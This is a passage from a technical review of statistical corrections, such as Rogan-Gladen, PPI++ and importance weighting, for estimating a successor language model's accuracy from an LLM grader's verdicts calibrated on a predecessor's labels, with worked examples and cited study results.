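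A different estimator would be correct if a different assumption held. Suppose the predictive values stay fixed and the pass rate is again 76%. The successor's true accuracy is then 0.70, and the error-rate correction gives an estimate 10 points too high. The grader's sensitivity on the successor would be about 0.95 and its specificity about 0.67. Such a shift is plausible, since *Variation in Verification* found that sensitivity rose and specificity fell as the models being graded improved. An evaluator who chooses the error-rate correction because it allows accuracy to change therefore also needs a reason to believe that the error rates stayed the same.

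### Why the same grader can have different error rates

Lee and colleagues justify fixed error rates by pointing out that evaluators usually use the same grader and the same prompt for old and new outputs. This guarantees something narrower, which is that any particular output would get the same verdict as before, apart from randomness in the grader. An error rate is an average over many outputs:

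P(pass given incorrect) = sum over all incorrect outputs of (share of the model's incorrect outputs that are this one) × (chance that the grader passes it)

Using the same grader and prompt keeps only the second part constant. The first part depends on the evaluated model, which is why specificity fell in the earlier example where most of the successor's mistakes were on hard questions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could make their assumption false.

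Crayton measured how much the error rates of an unchanged grading system can vary. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, under six styles of prompting, and the system checked their responses for unsupported claims. In a balanced sample of 288 responses, it did well overall, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and missed cases) of 0.916. But its false-alarm rate ranged from 1 in 38 under one style of prompt to 7 in 21 under another, though the counts are small and the differences between the six rates were not statistically significant. In a second sample, which matched responses by model and question, the system measured a 9.3-point increase in unsupported claims under one kind of prompt pressure, compared with 2.3 points according to the reference labels. Those labels came from another language model rather than people, and the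 study varied the prompts, not the generation of the model. Still, it shows that an unchanged grading system can distort a comparison when the responses change.

Fiedler compared two evaluated models directly, using questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro.

| Subject | Grader | J on Gemma 3 12B | J on Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |
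| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |

In biology, the differences are far too large to be chance, so the graders' error rates are clearly not fixed across models. In mathematics, the confidence intervals for the differences include zero, although the interval for Mistral Large also includes a gap of 0.25. The graders did worse on Gemma 3's biology answers, mainly because they caught few of its mistakes, even though Gemma 3 was about 5 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The two models come from different companies, so the gap may be larger than it would be between two releases from the same developer, but it shows that a grader doesn't automatically have the same error rates on a new model.

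### What could keep the error rates fixed

The usual argument for assuming label shift is that the label causes the features. For example, diseases cause symptoms, so when a disease becomes more common, the patients who have it should still show the same symptoms. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) associates label shift with cases like this, and covariate shift with cases where the features cause the label.

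AI outputs don't fit the medical pattern well, because the model writes an answer first and what it wrote determines whether the answer is correct. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) treats the grader's score and the human label as two parallel measurements of the same response. The medical argument might still apply if correctness and writing style both depend on whether the model has the relevant knowledge. The self-contradictions described earlier, which distinguish weak models, would then be symptoms of missing knowledge. For error rates to stay fixed, missing knowledge would have to produce the same symptoms in the new model as in the old one. Training that makes a model more fluent could easily change those symptoms.

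Fixed grader error rates are believable in two situations. The new model may make the same kinds of mistakes as the old one, in the same proportions, but fewer of them. Or the grader's errors may have a cause unrelated to the change of model. For example, a grader that compares names with a reference list may misgrade unusual spellings that both models use equally often.

More persuasive mistakes would lower specificity, so the error-rate correction would come out too high. They would also make a pass less trustworthy, while higher accuracy would make it more trustworthy. These two effects could offset each other by luck and leave the predictive values roughly unchanged. Grouping outputs by length or format won't help if the persuasive mistakes look just like correct answers.

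If the new model shares a style with the grader and the grader favors that style, the grader will pass more of the model's correct answers and more of its incorrect ones, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The pass rate will rise even if accuracy doesn't, and at least part of that rise will appear as improvement in any estimate calculated from the pass rate.

Suppose the predecessor failed every long programming task and the successor solves some of them. The old labeled set contains no correct outputs for those tasks, so it cannot be used to estimate the grader's sensitivity on them. An evaluator who applies the overall sensitivity assumes that the grader recognizes correct solutions to long tasks as reliably as correct solutions to short ones. Reweighting the old labels cannot remove the need for this assumption, because there are no correct long-task outputs to weight.

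A shift toward longer answers is easier to handle because the evaluator can measure length. Suppose the grader passes 90% of correct answers of any length but catches 90% of short mistakes and only 50% of long ones. The predecessor makes 300 short mistakes and 100 long ones, so the grader catches 320 of the 400, a specificity of 0.80. The successor is still 80% accurate, but three quarters of its correct answers and three quarters of its mistakes are long.

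| | Short answers | Long answers | All answers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor's outputs | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| New pass rate | 74% | 82% | 80% |
| Old specificity | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Old J | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Corrected accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The ordinary correction overstates the successor's accuracy by 6 points because it assumes the grader caught 80% of the mistakes in long answers. Correcting short and long answers separately, which Lee and colleagues suggest as an extension of their method, gives the right result. This requires only the weaker assumption that error rates are fixed among answers of similar length, rather than overall. But each group has fewer labels, and here specificity on long answers is estimated from only 100 old mistakes.

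### Why identical prompts are not enough

Running both models on exactly the same questions prevents evaluators from mistaking a change in the questions for a change in the model, but it doesn't make the answers alike. Landesberg and Narayan distinguish a shift in the prompts from what they call transport failure, in which the new system writes different kinds of responses even if the prompts are identical. If the grader is biased for or against those kinds of responses, the relationship between its scores and the human labels changes.

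Giving both models identical prompts can make covariate shift a worse assumption. If the features describe only the question, such as its subject and difficulty, they have the same distribution for both models. Every importance weight is then 1, and reweighting the old labels gives 0.60, the predecessor's accuracy. Covariate shift also assumes that the chance of a correct answer given the features is the same for both models, which here means that the successor is no better than the predecessor on any type of question. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) treats this situation as concept shift, where the distribution of the features stays the same but the chance of a correct answer given those features may change. Covariate shift is useful across models only if the features describe the answers.

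Even features of the answers may miss what has improved. Suppose an old model and a new model both write 300-word answers with three citations, but the new model's citations are more often real. If the evaluator records only the length and the number of citations, answers with the same features will be correct more often under the new model. Recording whether each citation exists would fix that particular problem. Statistical refinements don't remove the need to judge whether the recorded features are sufficient. For example, *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends PPI to covariate shift, but the distribution of labels given the features must still be the same in the old and new data.

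Landesberg and Narayan tested whether a learned relationship carries over to new systems when the prompts stay the same. They used responses from five systems to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They learned how a grader's scores relate to reference labels on a base system, then applied that relationship to the other four. It carried over to a copy of the base system, a premium model and a system with a different prompt. It failed on a system they had made deliberately unhelpful, overestimating its average quality by 0.31. The success with the premium model is encouraging for people evaluating an ordinary successor to an older model, and the failure is an extreme case. But the reference labels came from GPT-5, so the study tested whether one model's scores can predict another model's labels, and human labels may behave differently.

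### What unlabeled outputs can and cannot reveal

The successor's outputs and the grader's verdicts on them cost little to collect, so an evaluator should learn as much as possible from them before paying for new labels. The evaluator can use them to check whether the successor writes longer answers, uses a different format or attempts tasks that its predecessor refused. The evaluator can also use them to calculate importance weights and the size of each group for a grouped correction. If an important feature has changed, overall error rates estimated from the old labels are suspect.

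Occasionally the verdicts alone can disprove the assumption that the error rates have stayed the same. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, the pass rate must lie between 20%, for a model that is always wrong, and 90%, for one that is always right. A successor's pass rate of 95% on a large sample would therefore prove that the error rates had changed. But a pass rate of 76% does not determine the true accuracy, as the first section showed, however many verdicts the evaluator collects.

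*A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (Chow, 2022) explains that unlabeled data from a new setting contain no information about how labels relate to features there. That information must come from an assumption or new labels.

Methods that seem to need no new labels still assume that some relationship stays the same. Lipton and colleagues test for label shift using unlabeled data. Tenzer and colleagues show that if the grader behaves the same way given the true label, any change in the distribution of its verdicts must come from a change in the model's accuracy. Otherwise, the grader's errors could cause the same change.

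Tenzer and colleagues compared a Llama model with a Qwen model on mathematics questions, using a larger Qwen model as the grader, which marked answers correct if they matched its own. They note that the method requires the grader to be equally accurate on both models' outputs. But Kim and colleagues found that graders of this type inflate the scores of models from their own company. If this grader shares more mistakes with the smaller Qwen model than with the Llama model, some of the apparent difference in accuracy will come from the grading.

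Fresh labels can measure scoring errors that unlabeled outputs can't reveal. Suppose an evaluator uses the old labels to predict the chance that each of the successor's outputs is correct. Landesberg and Narayan show that the error in the resulting score is exactly the average of the human label minus the prediction across the successor's outputs. People can estimate this average by labeling a random sample, without knowing why the old relationship changed. In the running example, predictions based on the old predictive values average 0.70 and the true labels average 0.80, so the fresh labels would average about 0.10 higher than the predictions.

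An average error of zero means the overall score is right, but the predictions could still be too high for long answers and too low for short ones. An evaluator who wants to act on individual verdicts needs to check the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately, which requires enough fresh labels on both correct and incorrect outputs.

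## Can the grader's old error rates be applied to the new model?

The grader's old error rates give a good estimate of the new model's accuracy if the grader distinguishes correct from incorrect outputs well and has similar error rates on both models' outputs. If it distinguishes them poorly, a small change in its error rates between models can make the estimate very inaccurate. When Fiedler took error rates measured on one real model's outputs and applied them to another's, the corrected estimates were less accurate than the raw pass rates in all eight comparisons.

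### How the correction works

The error-rate correction comes from medicine. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that misses some patients and wrongly flags some healthy people. Statisticians call it the Rogan-Gladen correction. To derive it, take the pass-rate equation from the first section, collect the terms that contain the true accuracy, and solve for it:

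pass rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true accuracy

true accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ J

In the first line, 1 − specificity is the pass rate of a model that gets everything wrong (20% in the running example). Each point of accuracy raises the pass rate by J points.

The pass rate and both error rates are estimates, so the corrected accuracy has a margin of error. Lee and colleagues calculate it with a method that Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel published in 2014 for estimating how common a disease is. The core of it is this variance formula:

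variance = [p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − a)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ m₀ + a² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ m₁] ÷ J²

Here p is the successor's pass rate, a is its corrected accuracy and n is the number of its outputs the grader has marked. The old labels cover m₀ incorrect and m₁ correct outputs. The three terms in the brackets are the uncertainty from the pass rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. For small samples, the method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used to estimate each error rate.

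With 1,000 grader verdicts on the successor, the margin of error in the running example is 4.8 percentage points. Even with unlimited verdicts it would be 3.0 points, because the error rates estimated from the old labels are themselves uncertain. Labeling 1,000 of the successor's outputs directly would be more precise, with a margin of 2.5 points.

Lee and colleagues found that the resulting intervals were reliable in the conditions they tested. In simulations with 200 labels and 1,000 verdicts, close to 95% of the intervals contained the true accuracy, whatever its value. They also tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, and estimated the error rates from a random tenth of each model's labeled comparisons. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. In this test, the labels were always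 for the model whose win rate was being estimated, so the results support the formula but don't show that it works with a predecessor's labels.

The method extends to graders that give more than two grades. The evaluator inverts a matrix instead of dividing by J, and the matrix holds the probability of each verdict for each true grade (36 probabilities on a six-point scale). Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that scored conference papers and favored the middle of the scale. It put about 312 of 1,000 papers in a category that actually contained 250. The correction reduced that to about 265, but the corrected count varied about five times as much from run to run as the uncorrected one.

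### When the error rates have changed

Suppose the evaluator uses the old error rates, but the grader behaves differently on the successor's outputs. A rise in sensitivity increases the pass rate in proportion to the share of correct outputs. A fall in specificity increases it in proportion to the share of incorrect outputs. The correction treats this increase as extra accuracy and divides it by the old J. Fiedler derives the resulting error, which can be written as:

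bias = [true accuracy × rise in sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × fall in specificity] ÷ old J

In the running example, suppose specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.60 while sensitivity stays at 0.90. The grader passes 720 of the successor's 800 correct outputs and 80 of its 200 incorrect ones, so the pass rate is 80%, which happens to equal the true rate. Correcting it with the old error rates raises it to (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.70 = 0.857. The bias formula gives the same error, 0.20 × 0.20 ÷ 0.70 = 0.057.

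The margin of error does not reflect this bias, because the variance formula accounts only for random variation in the samples. With 1,000 verdicts, the 95% interval would run from about 0.81 to 0.90 and miss the true value of 0.80. With 10,000 verdicts, it would narrow to about 0.82 to 0.89, making the evaluator more confident in a wrong estimate.

A weaker grader makes both problems worse. The table keeps the successor's accuracy at 0.80, with 1,000 old labels and 1,000 new verdicts.

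| Old sensitivity | Old specificity | Old J | Margin of error if nothing changes | Corrected accuracy if specificity falls by 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 4.8 points | 0.857 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 8.3 points | 0.880 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 14.3 points | 0.933 |

The variance contains the factor 1 ÷ J², which is 2.0 when J is 0.70 and 11.1 when J is 0.30. The margin of error, which depends on the square root of the variance, triples between the first row and the last. Part of that increase occurs because error rates are harder to estimate when they are near one half. Because of this instability, the corrected figure can be less accurate than the raw one even when the error rates haven't changed. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Matthias Greiner, who showed that the corrected figure can have a larger average squared error.

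When the successor is usually right, a small change in the grader's sensitivity biases the corrected accuracy as much as a large change in its specificity. At a true accuracy of 0.80, a 5-point rise in sensitivity causes the same bias as a 20-point fall in specificity. If both happen, as in *Variation in Verification*, the grader has become more lenient and the biases add up, giving a corrected accuracy of 0.914. If sensitivity fell by 5 points instead, the two biases would cancel.

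### Why comparisons are more fragile than single scores

Evaluators often want to know how much better the successor is than its predecessor. If the grader has the same error rates on both, the true gap is the gap in pass rates divided by J. If the error rates differ, the bias doesn't cancel in the comparison, because the old rates are correct for the predecessor and only the successor's estimate is biased. The gap between two models is also usually much smaller than either model's score, so the same bias matters more. An error of 5.7 points is modest for a score of 80% but larger than many real improvements.

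The bias can make a worse model appear better. Suppose the successor has an accuracy of 0.57, slightly below the predecessor's 0.60, and the grader's specificity on its outputs is again 0.60. The pass rate is 68.5%, and the correction gives an accuracy of 0.69, so the successor appears to be 9 points better than the predecessor when it is actually 3 points worse.

Chance errors also grow, because both pass rates contribute to them. Fiedler recommends running both models on the same questions and calculating the difference question by question, so the estimate accounts for how similarly the two models perform. Uncertainty about J adds a term to the variance of the gap that is proportional to 1 ÷ J⁴.

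Dividing by J also enlarges the raw gap without changing its sign, as long as J is positive. If the wrong model has the higher raw pass rate, the correction therefore increases its lead.

### Why PPI offers no way around this

Prediction-powered inference doesn't normally divide by J, but it has to when the labels come from the predecessor, so it is no safer than the Rogan-Gladen estimate. Its refined version, PPI++, starts from the accuracy in the labeled sample and adds a multiple of the difference in pass rate between the unlabeled outputs and that sample. If the labeled sample comes from the successor, the two pass rates differ only by chance, so any fixed multiplier gives an unbiased estimate and PPI++ can choose the most precise one. If the sample comes from the predecessor, the pass rates reflect a real difference between the models, and the multiplier has to be 1 ÷ J, as the previous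 section explained. Fiedler shows that PPI++ then gives exactly the Rogan-Gladen estimate, because the predecessor's accuracy, pass rate and error rates all come from the same labels.

Which model the labels come from matters most when the grader is weak. As J approaches zero, the best multiplier also approaches zero if the labels come from the successor, so PPI++ gives the grader's scores less and less weight and relies on the human labels. The multiplier instead grows without limit if the labels come from the predecessor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. The proof assumes that the labeled outputs are a random sample of those being scored, so the advantage disappears when all the labels come from another model.

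### Simulations of a grader that treats two models differently

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose accuracies differed by 5 points. For each model, the grader's sensitivity equaled its specificity. In one set of simulations, Fiedler kept J 0.05 higher on the more accurate model while varying its level on both. In the other set, Fiedler held J at 0.30 on the less accurate model and gradually raised it on the more accurate one.

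When J differed by only 0.05, the 95% intervals from the shared error rates missed the true gap too often at moderate values of J, and even more often at low values. In the second set, the bias grew steadily with the difference in J. At a difference of 0.30, the correction was more biased than the raw pass rates, and its intervals contained the true gap less often.

Using the old error rates can make the corrected accuracy as wrong when the grader has improved as when it has gotten worse. Suppose the grader's sensitivity and specificity both rise from 0.65 on the old model to 0.80 on a new model that is 80% accurate. J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) doubles from 0.30 to 0.60, and the grader passes 68% of the new model's answers. Correcting that pass rate with the old error rates gives an accuracy of 110%, which is impossible.

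In Fiedler's simulations, estimating separate error rates for each model removed much of the bias, but the estimates sometimes varied too much to compete with other methods. PPI++ with human labels on each model's outputs performed best, and its intervals contained the true gap close to 95% of the time across the simulations. Fiedler notes that the simulated conditions favored methods that use labels on both models' outputs.

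### A test on two real models

Fiedler's study also measured what happens when an evaluator uses the same grader error rates for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, whose J values on MMLU-Pro can differ widely. The graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer letter and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The study used the benchmark's answer key instead of human labels.

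The labels came from a random third of the questions, about 430 in mathematics and 239 in biology, and the rest were used to test the estimates. Qwen 2.5 was the existing model with labels, and Gemma 3 was the new model without any. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's. The PPI++ estimates use the same total number of labels, split between the two models.

| Subject | Grader | True gap | Raw gap | Gap with shared error rates (95% interval) | PPI++ with labels from both models |
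|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.009 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 (−0.106 to −0.010) | −0.008 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | +0.149 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) | +0.137 |
| Law | Mistral Large | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 (−0.071 to +0.374) | +0.011 |
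| Law | Gemma 4 31B | +0.026 | −0.040 | −0.081 (−0.177 to +0.011) | +0.010 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 (+0.122 to +0.319) | +0.044 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.029 (−0.046 to +0.108) | +0.055 |

The worst failure was in biology. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as the grader, correcting with the shared error rates put it 33 points behind, and the whole interval was below zero. The correction estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 0.24, when it was 0.77.

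Most of that error came from sensitivity. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen 2.5's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's, while its specificity was low on both models (0.40 and 0.35). According to the bias formula, these differences alone would lower Gemma 3's estimate by about 46 points, and the actual error was 52. Gemma 4 31B, a grader from a different company, also passed 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers. This suggests that the cause lay in how Gemma 3 wrote its answers, but the study doesn't identify it.

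Using labels from both models didn't fully solve the problem in biology. With Mistral Large as the grader and separate error rates for each model, the interval for the gap between the models ran from −0.635 to +0.528, too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly identified the better model but overstated its lead, and the true gap was just outside its interval of +0.059 to +0.237.

In all eight rows, the shared error rates gave a less accurate gap than the raw pass rates. The correction divides the raw gap by Qwen 2.5's J, which helps when the raw gap has the right sign and is too small, as it would be if the error rates were fixed. But in five rows the raw gap had the wrong sign, and in the others it was already about right or too large. Where the raw gap was about right, that was luck. With Mistral Large as the grader in law, models that were 33% and 31% accurate had pass rates of 72% and 70%,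 and the two errors canceled in the gap.

The shared error rates did better on Gemma 3's own score, bringing it closer to the truth in three of the eight cases. The law score from Mistral Large fell from 0.72 to 0.35, but the interval around 0.35 ran from 0 to 0.65.

These results don't show that the correction always harms comparisons. The eight rows aren't independent, because both graders judged the same answers and each subject had only one random split between labeled and test questions. All the true gaps were below 5 points. With a gap of 20 points, as in the running example, the difference in raw pass rates would be more likely to have the right sign and be too small.

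### What a check on J can miss

Collot and colleagues recommend J for choosing a grader because it doesn't depend on how many outputs are correct. Fiedler also uses J to judge whether a corrected score is trustworthy. The evaluator checks that J is high enough for a stable estimate and differs little between the two models.

Fiedler warns that a confidence interval for the difference that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing error rates. In the mathematics results, both graders had moderate J values and intervals that included zero, but the intervals were too wide to rule out a harmful difference. The shared error rates put Gemma 3 clearly behind when the models were practically tied.

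J can also stay the same when the grader's error rates change, because it weights sensitivity and specificity equally. If the grader becomes more lenient, sensitivity may rise by as much as specificity falls. In the running example, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.75 still give a J of 0.70, but using the old error rates would give the successor an estimated accuracy of 0.87 instead of 0.80.

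Similarly, in engineering, Mistral Large's specificity was 0.159 lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen 2.5, and its sensitivity was 0.055 higher. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but the one for specificity did not. The bias formula predicts that Gemma 3's score would be about 26 points too high, and the actual error was 22 points. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in Mistral Large's sensitivity also excluded zero. An evaluator who has labels from both models should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately and put the differences into the bias formula.

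### Assuming only a range of error rates

An evaluator who doubts that the error rates are exactly the same may still assume that they lie within certain limits, which can come from earlier validations. *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines such limits with a few human labels and many grader verdicts, both on the outputs of the model being evaluated.

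The method looks for the values of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed data most likely. A labeled output has four possible outcomes:

- **Correct and passed:** accuracy × sensitivity
- **Correct and rejected:** accuracy × (1 − sensitivity)
- **Incorrect and passed:** (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)
- **Incorrect and rejected:** (1 − accuracy) × specificity

For an unlabeled output, only the total chance of a pass or a rejection matters. The algorithm starts from the error rates in the labeled sample and adjusts all three values in small steps that make the data more likely. If a step takes an error rate outside its limits, the algorithm resets that rate to the nearest limit.

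Shen and colleagues tested the method mainly with 50 labels and 10,000 verdicts. Without limits on the grader's error rates, it performed about as well as PPI++. With limits that contained the true rates, its estimates varied less than those of PPI++ and had a smaller average squared error. The advantage was greatest when labels were few, the grader was poor or the limits were narrow.

Wrong limits on the grader's error rates introduce bias. When Shen and colleagues centered narrow limits (5% either side) far from the true rates, the method could do worse than PPI++. Limits of 15% either side were safer. These percentages are relative to the error rate, so 15% either side of a 5.3% error rate covers only 4.5% to 6.1%.

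The researchers also applied limits from one dataset to another. In one test, the grader wrongly rejected 12.6% of a small Llama model's correct classifications on a hate-speech dataset but only 6.3% on a dataset of toxic comments. Limits centered on the first figure would need to extend 50% either side to include the second. The method did slightly worse than PPI++ with narrow limits and better with wider ones. The evaluated model and the grader stayed the same in these tests, so the results don't show how wide the limits must be when the model changes.

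Even without fresh labels, assumed limits on the grader's sensitivity and specificity put limits on the successor's accuracy. The lowest possible accuracy comes from pairing the lowest specificity with the highest sensitivity, and the highest comes from pairing the highest specificity with the lowest sensitivity. In the running example, if the evaluator assumes a sensitivity between 0.85 and 0.95 and a specificity between 0.60 and 0.80, a pass rate of 76% puts the successor's accuracy between 0.65 and 0.86, before allowing for chance.

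Fiedler's results suggest that safe limits may have to be wider. The largest differences between the two models were 0.24 in sensitivity and 0.16 in specificity. If the old error rates could be wrong by that much in either direction, the successor's accuracy could be anywhere from about 0.63 to 1. That whole range is above the predecessor's 0.60, so an evaluator who trusts the limits could conclude that the successor is probably better, but not by how much.

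## Can old labeled outputs be reweighted to resemble the new model's outputs?

Evaluators can reweight old labeled outputs to match the new model's outputs on a few measured features, such as length or topic. This corrects for a change in the mix of outputs, but not for changes among outputs that share the same features, such as more persuasive mistakes. Weighting on the full text would cover those changes in principle, but two models' long texts overlap too little for it to work well. When Landesberg and Narayan tried it, the weighted estimates ranked pairs of systems no better than chance.

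### How importance weighting works

Suppose 80% of the old model's outputs are short and 20% are long, while 30% of the new model's are short and 70% are long. The grader, which is not the one in the running example, agrees with people on 95% of short outputs and 75% of long ones. People have labeled 1,000 of the old model's outputs.

| | Short outputs | Long outputs | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
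| Old labeled outputs | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share of the successor's outputs | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Importance weight | 0.375 | 3.5 | 1 on average |
| Weighted count | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Grader's accuracy | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.91 unweighted, 0.81 weighted |

Each output's weight is the share of its kind among the successor's outputs divided by the share among the predecessor's, so a long output counts 0.70 ÷ 0.20 = 3.5 times. Reweighting lowers the grader's overall accuracy from 0.91 to 0.81, although the grader is no worse on either kind of output.

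The same step works for any set of features X. If a(X) is the grader's accuracy on outputs with those features, then:

accuracy on the successor = sum of P_new(X) × a(X) = sum of P_old(X) × [P_new(X) ÷ P_old(X)] × a(X)

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight. The last expression is an average over the predecessor's outputs, so the evaluator can estimate it from old labels. Replacing a(X) with the share of outputs that are correct gives the successor's score instead.

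Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, state the two conditions that make reweighting valid. The quantity being averaged must depend on X in the same way for both models (invariance), and the predecessor must have produced every kind of output that the successor produces (overlap). If the predecessor never wrote a long output, computing the weight for long outputs would require dividing by zero.

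If invariance fails, the weighted estimate is wrong and nothing in the calculation shows it. Suppose the grader's accuracy on the successor's long outputs is really 0.65. Its overall accuracy is then 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.74, but the weighted old labels still give 0.81.

Invariance can also fail when the grader's error rates stay fixed, because its accuracy also depends on how many outputs are correct. For example, if the grader passes 90% of correct long outputs and rejects 50% of incorrect ones, its accuracy on long outputs is 75% when the old model gets 62.5% of them right, but 85% when the new model gets 87.5% right. Reweighting the old outputs doesn't capture this rise. The grouped error-rate correction from the third section avoids this problem.

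### What weighting costs in precision

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because it depends heavily on a few outputs. The effective sample size measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,562.5, so based on the weights alone, the 1,000 old labels are equivalent to about 390 fresh ones. But the grader's accuracy is harder to estimate on long outputs, which carry most of the weight, so the old labels are equivalent to only about 330 labels on random outputs from the successor. Their margin of error is 4.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for 1,000 fresh labels.

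Adding features can restore invariance, but it reduces precision further. Suppose the grader is right on 77.5% of long outputs without tables and 52.5% of those with them. A tenth of the predecessor's long outputs have tables, so the grader is right on 75% of its long outputs overall. Half of the successor's long outputs have tables, which explains the fall to 65%.

| Features used for weighting | Estimated accuracy (truth: 0.74) | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
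|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 1,000 | 1.8 points |
| Length | 0.81 | 390 | 4.2 points |
| Length and tables | 0.74 | 145 | 8.0 points |

Weighting on both features removes the 7-point bias but almost doubles the margin of error, because 20 old outputs with tables now represent 35% of the successor's outputs. Adding more features would make invariance more believable, because the evaluator would have to assume less about what the weighting leaves out, but it would also reduce overlap by creating combinations that the predecessor rarely or never produced.

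Evaluators can also weaken the weights. Zhang and colleagues raise each weight to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting), and average the results across several powers. With a power of one half, the effective sample size in the length example would rise from 390 to about 750, but the estimate would be 0.86, only about halfway from the unweighted 0.91 to the fully weighted 0.81. Zhang and colleagues choose how much to weaken the weights based on how well a regression model predicts, so an evaluator who wants an average score can't adopt their choice directly.

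### Ways to obtain the weights

**Token probabilities.** A language model writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. The evaluator computes this probability for an old response under both models, without generating new text, and divides the successor's probability by the predecessor's to get the response's weight. Because the weight is based on the full prompt and response, invariance holds almost by definition.

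Reweighting is difficult because small differences between the two models' token probabilities multiply over a response, leaving little overlap between their output distributions. If the new model gives each token in a 300-token response a probability just 3% lower than the old model does, the response's weight is 0.97 to the power of 300, or about one ten-thousandth. The method also requires token probabilities that many evaluators can't get. Landesberg and Narayan found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not provide them for chat models, and that only one company hosting open models did so reliably.

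**A classifier.** The evaluator can train a classifier to tell old outputs from new ones and convert its answers into weights:

weight = (chance that the output is new ÷ chance that it is old) × (number of old training outputs ÷ number of new ones)

With equal numbers of old and new outputs, an old output to which the classifier assigns an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of 4. *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (Loog, 2021) reviews such methods and notes that estimating the ratio of the two distributions directly usually works better than estimating each distribution separately and dividing.

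When a classifier separates the two models' outputs too well, rescaling the weights can hide how little those outputs overlap. Suppose the classifier gives every old output a 1% chance of being new, so every weight is about 0.01. Evaluators commonly rescale the weights to average 1. Every weight then equals 1, the effective sample size is the full 1,000, and the estimate is the unweighted old accuracy. Correct weights should average about 1 before rescaling, so an average of 0.01 suggests that the outputs hardly overlap.

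Loog proposes a simpler method, in which each new output adds one to the weight of the most similar old output. A version that starts every weight at one did best overall on 14 standard classification datasets with an artificial shift, but none of these datasets consisted of text written by language models. The method matches each new output to an old one even if the two are very different, so an evaluator should check how close the matches are.

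To match the new model's outputs on a few chosen features, such as length or topic, the evaluator can compare shares, as in the example above. If only averages are available for the new model, such as its mean output length, entropy balancing finds the weights closest to equal that make the old outputs match those averages.

In *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026) studied cases where the relationship between features and labels changes too. They model the change as random and show that, in large samples, a partial adjustment predicts at least as well as full balancing. In their model, the variance of an average over n old observations is proportional to 1/n plus a constant that reflects the strength of the shift. If that constant were 1/400, 1,000 old labels would be as informative as about 290 labels with no shift, and no number of old labels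 would be more informative than 400 labels with no shift. But developers train a new model to be better, so its outputs will probably change in a consistent direction instead of at random.

**The grader's verdict or score** is always available as a feature, but it is a poor choice when the successor's accuracy has changed. In the running example, the pass rate rises from 62% to 76%, so passed outputs get a weight of 1.23 and rejected ones 0.63. The effective sample size is high, at 923, but the estimate is 0.70, the same as from the predictive-value correction, while the true value is 0.80.

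Landesberg and Narayan found a similar bias on 9,999 human preferences between pairs of chatbot responses. They used labels to learn how often the first response won at each grader score. This method relies on the same invariance as weighting on the score. The first response won about 51% of the time in the data they scored. When it won 30% of the time in the labeled data, the score-based estimate was 14 points too low, and when it won 70% of the time, the estimate was 14 points too high. The error-rate correction stayed within a point of the truth on average. But when the labeled and scored data had the same win rate, the score-based method was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.009 compared with 0.032.

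### A test of weights based on full texts

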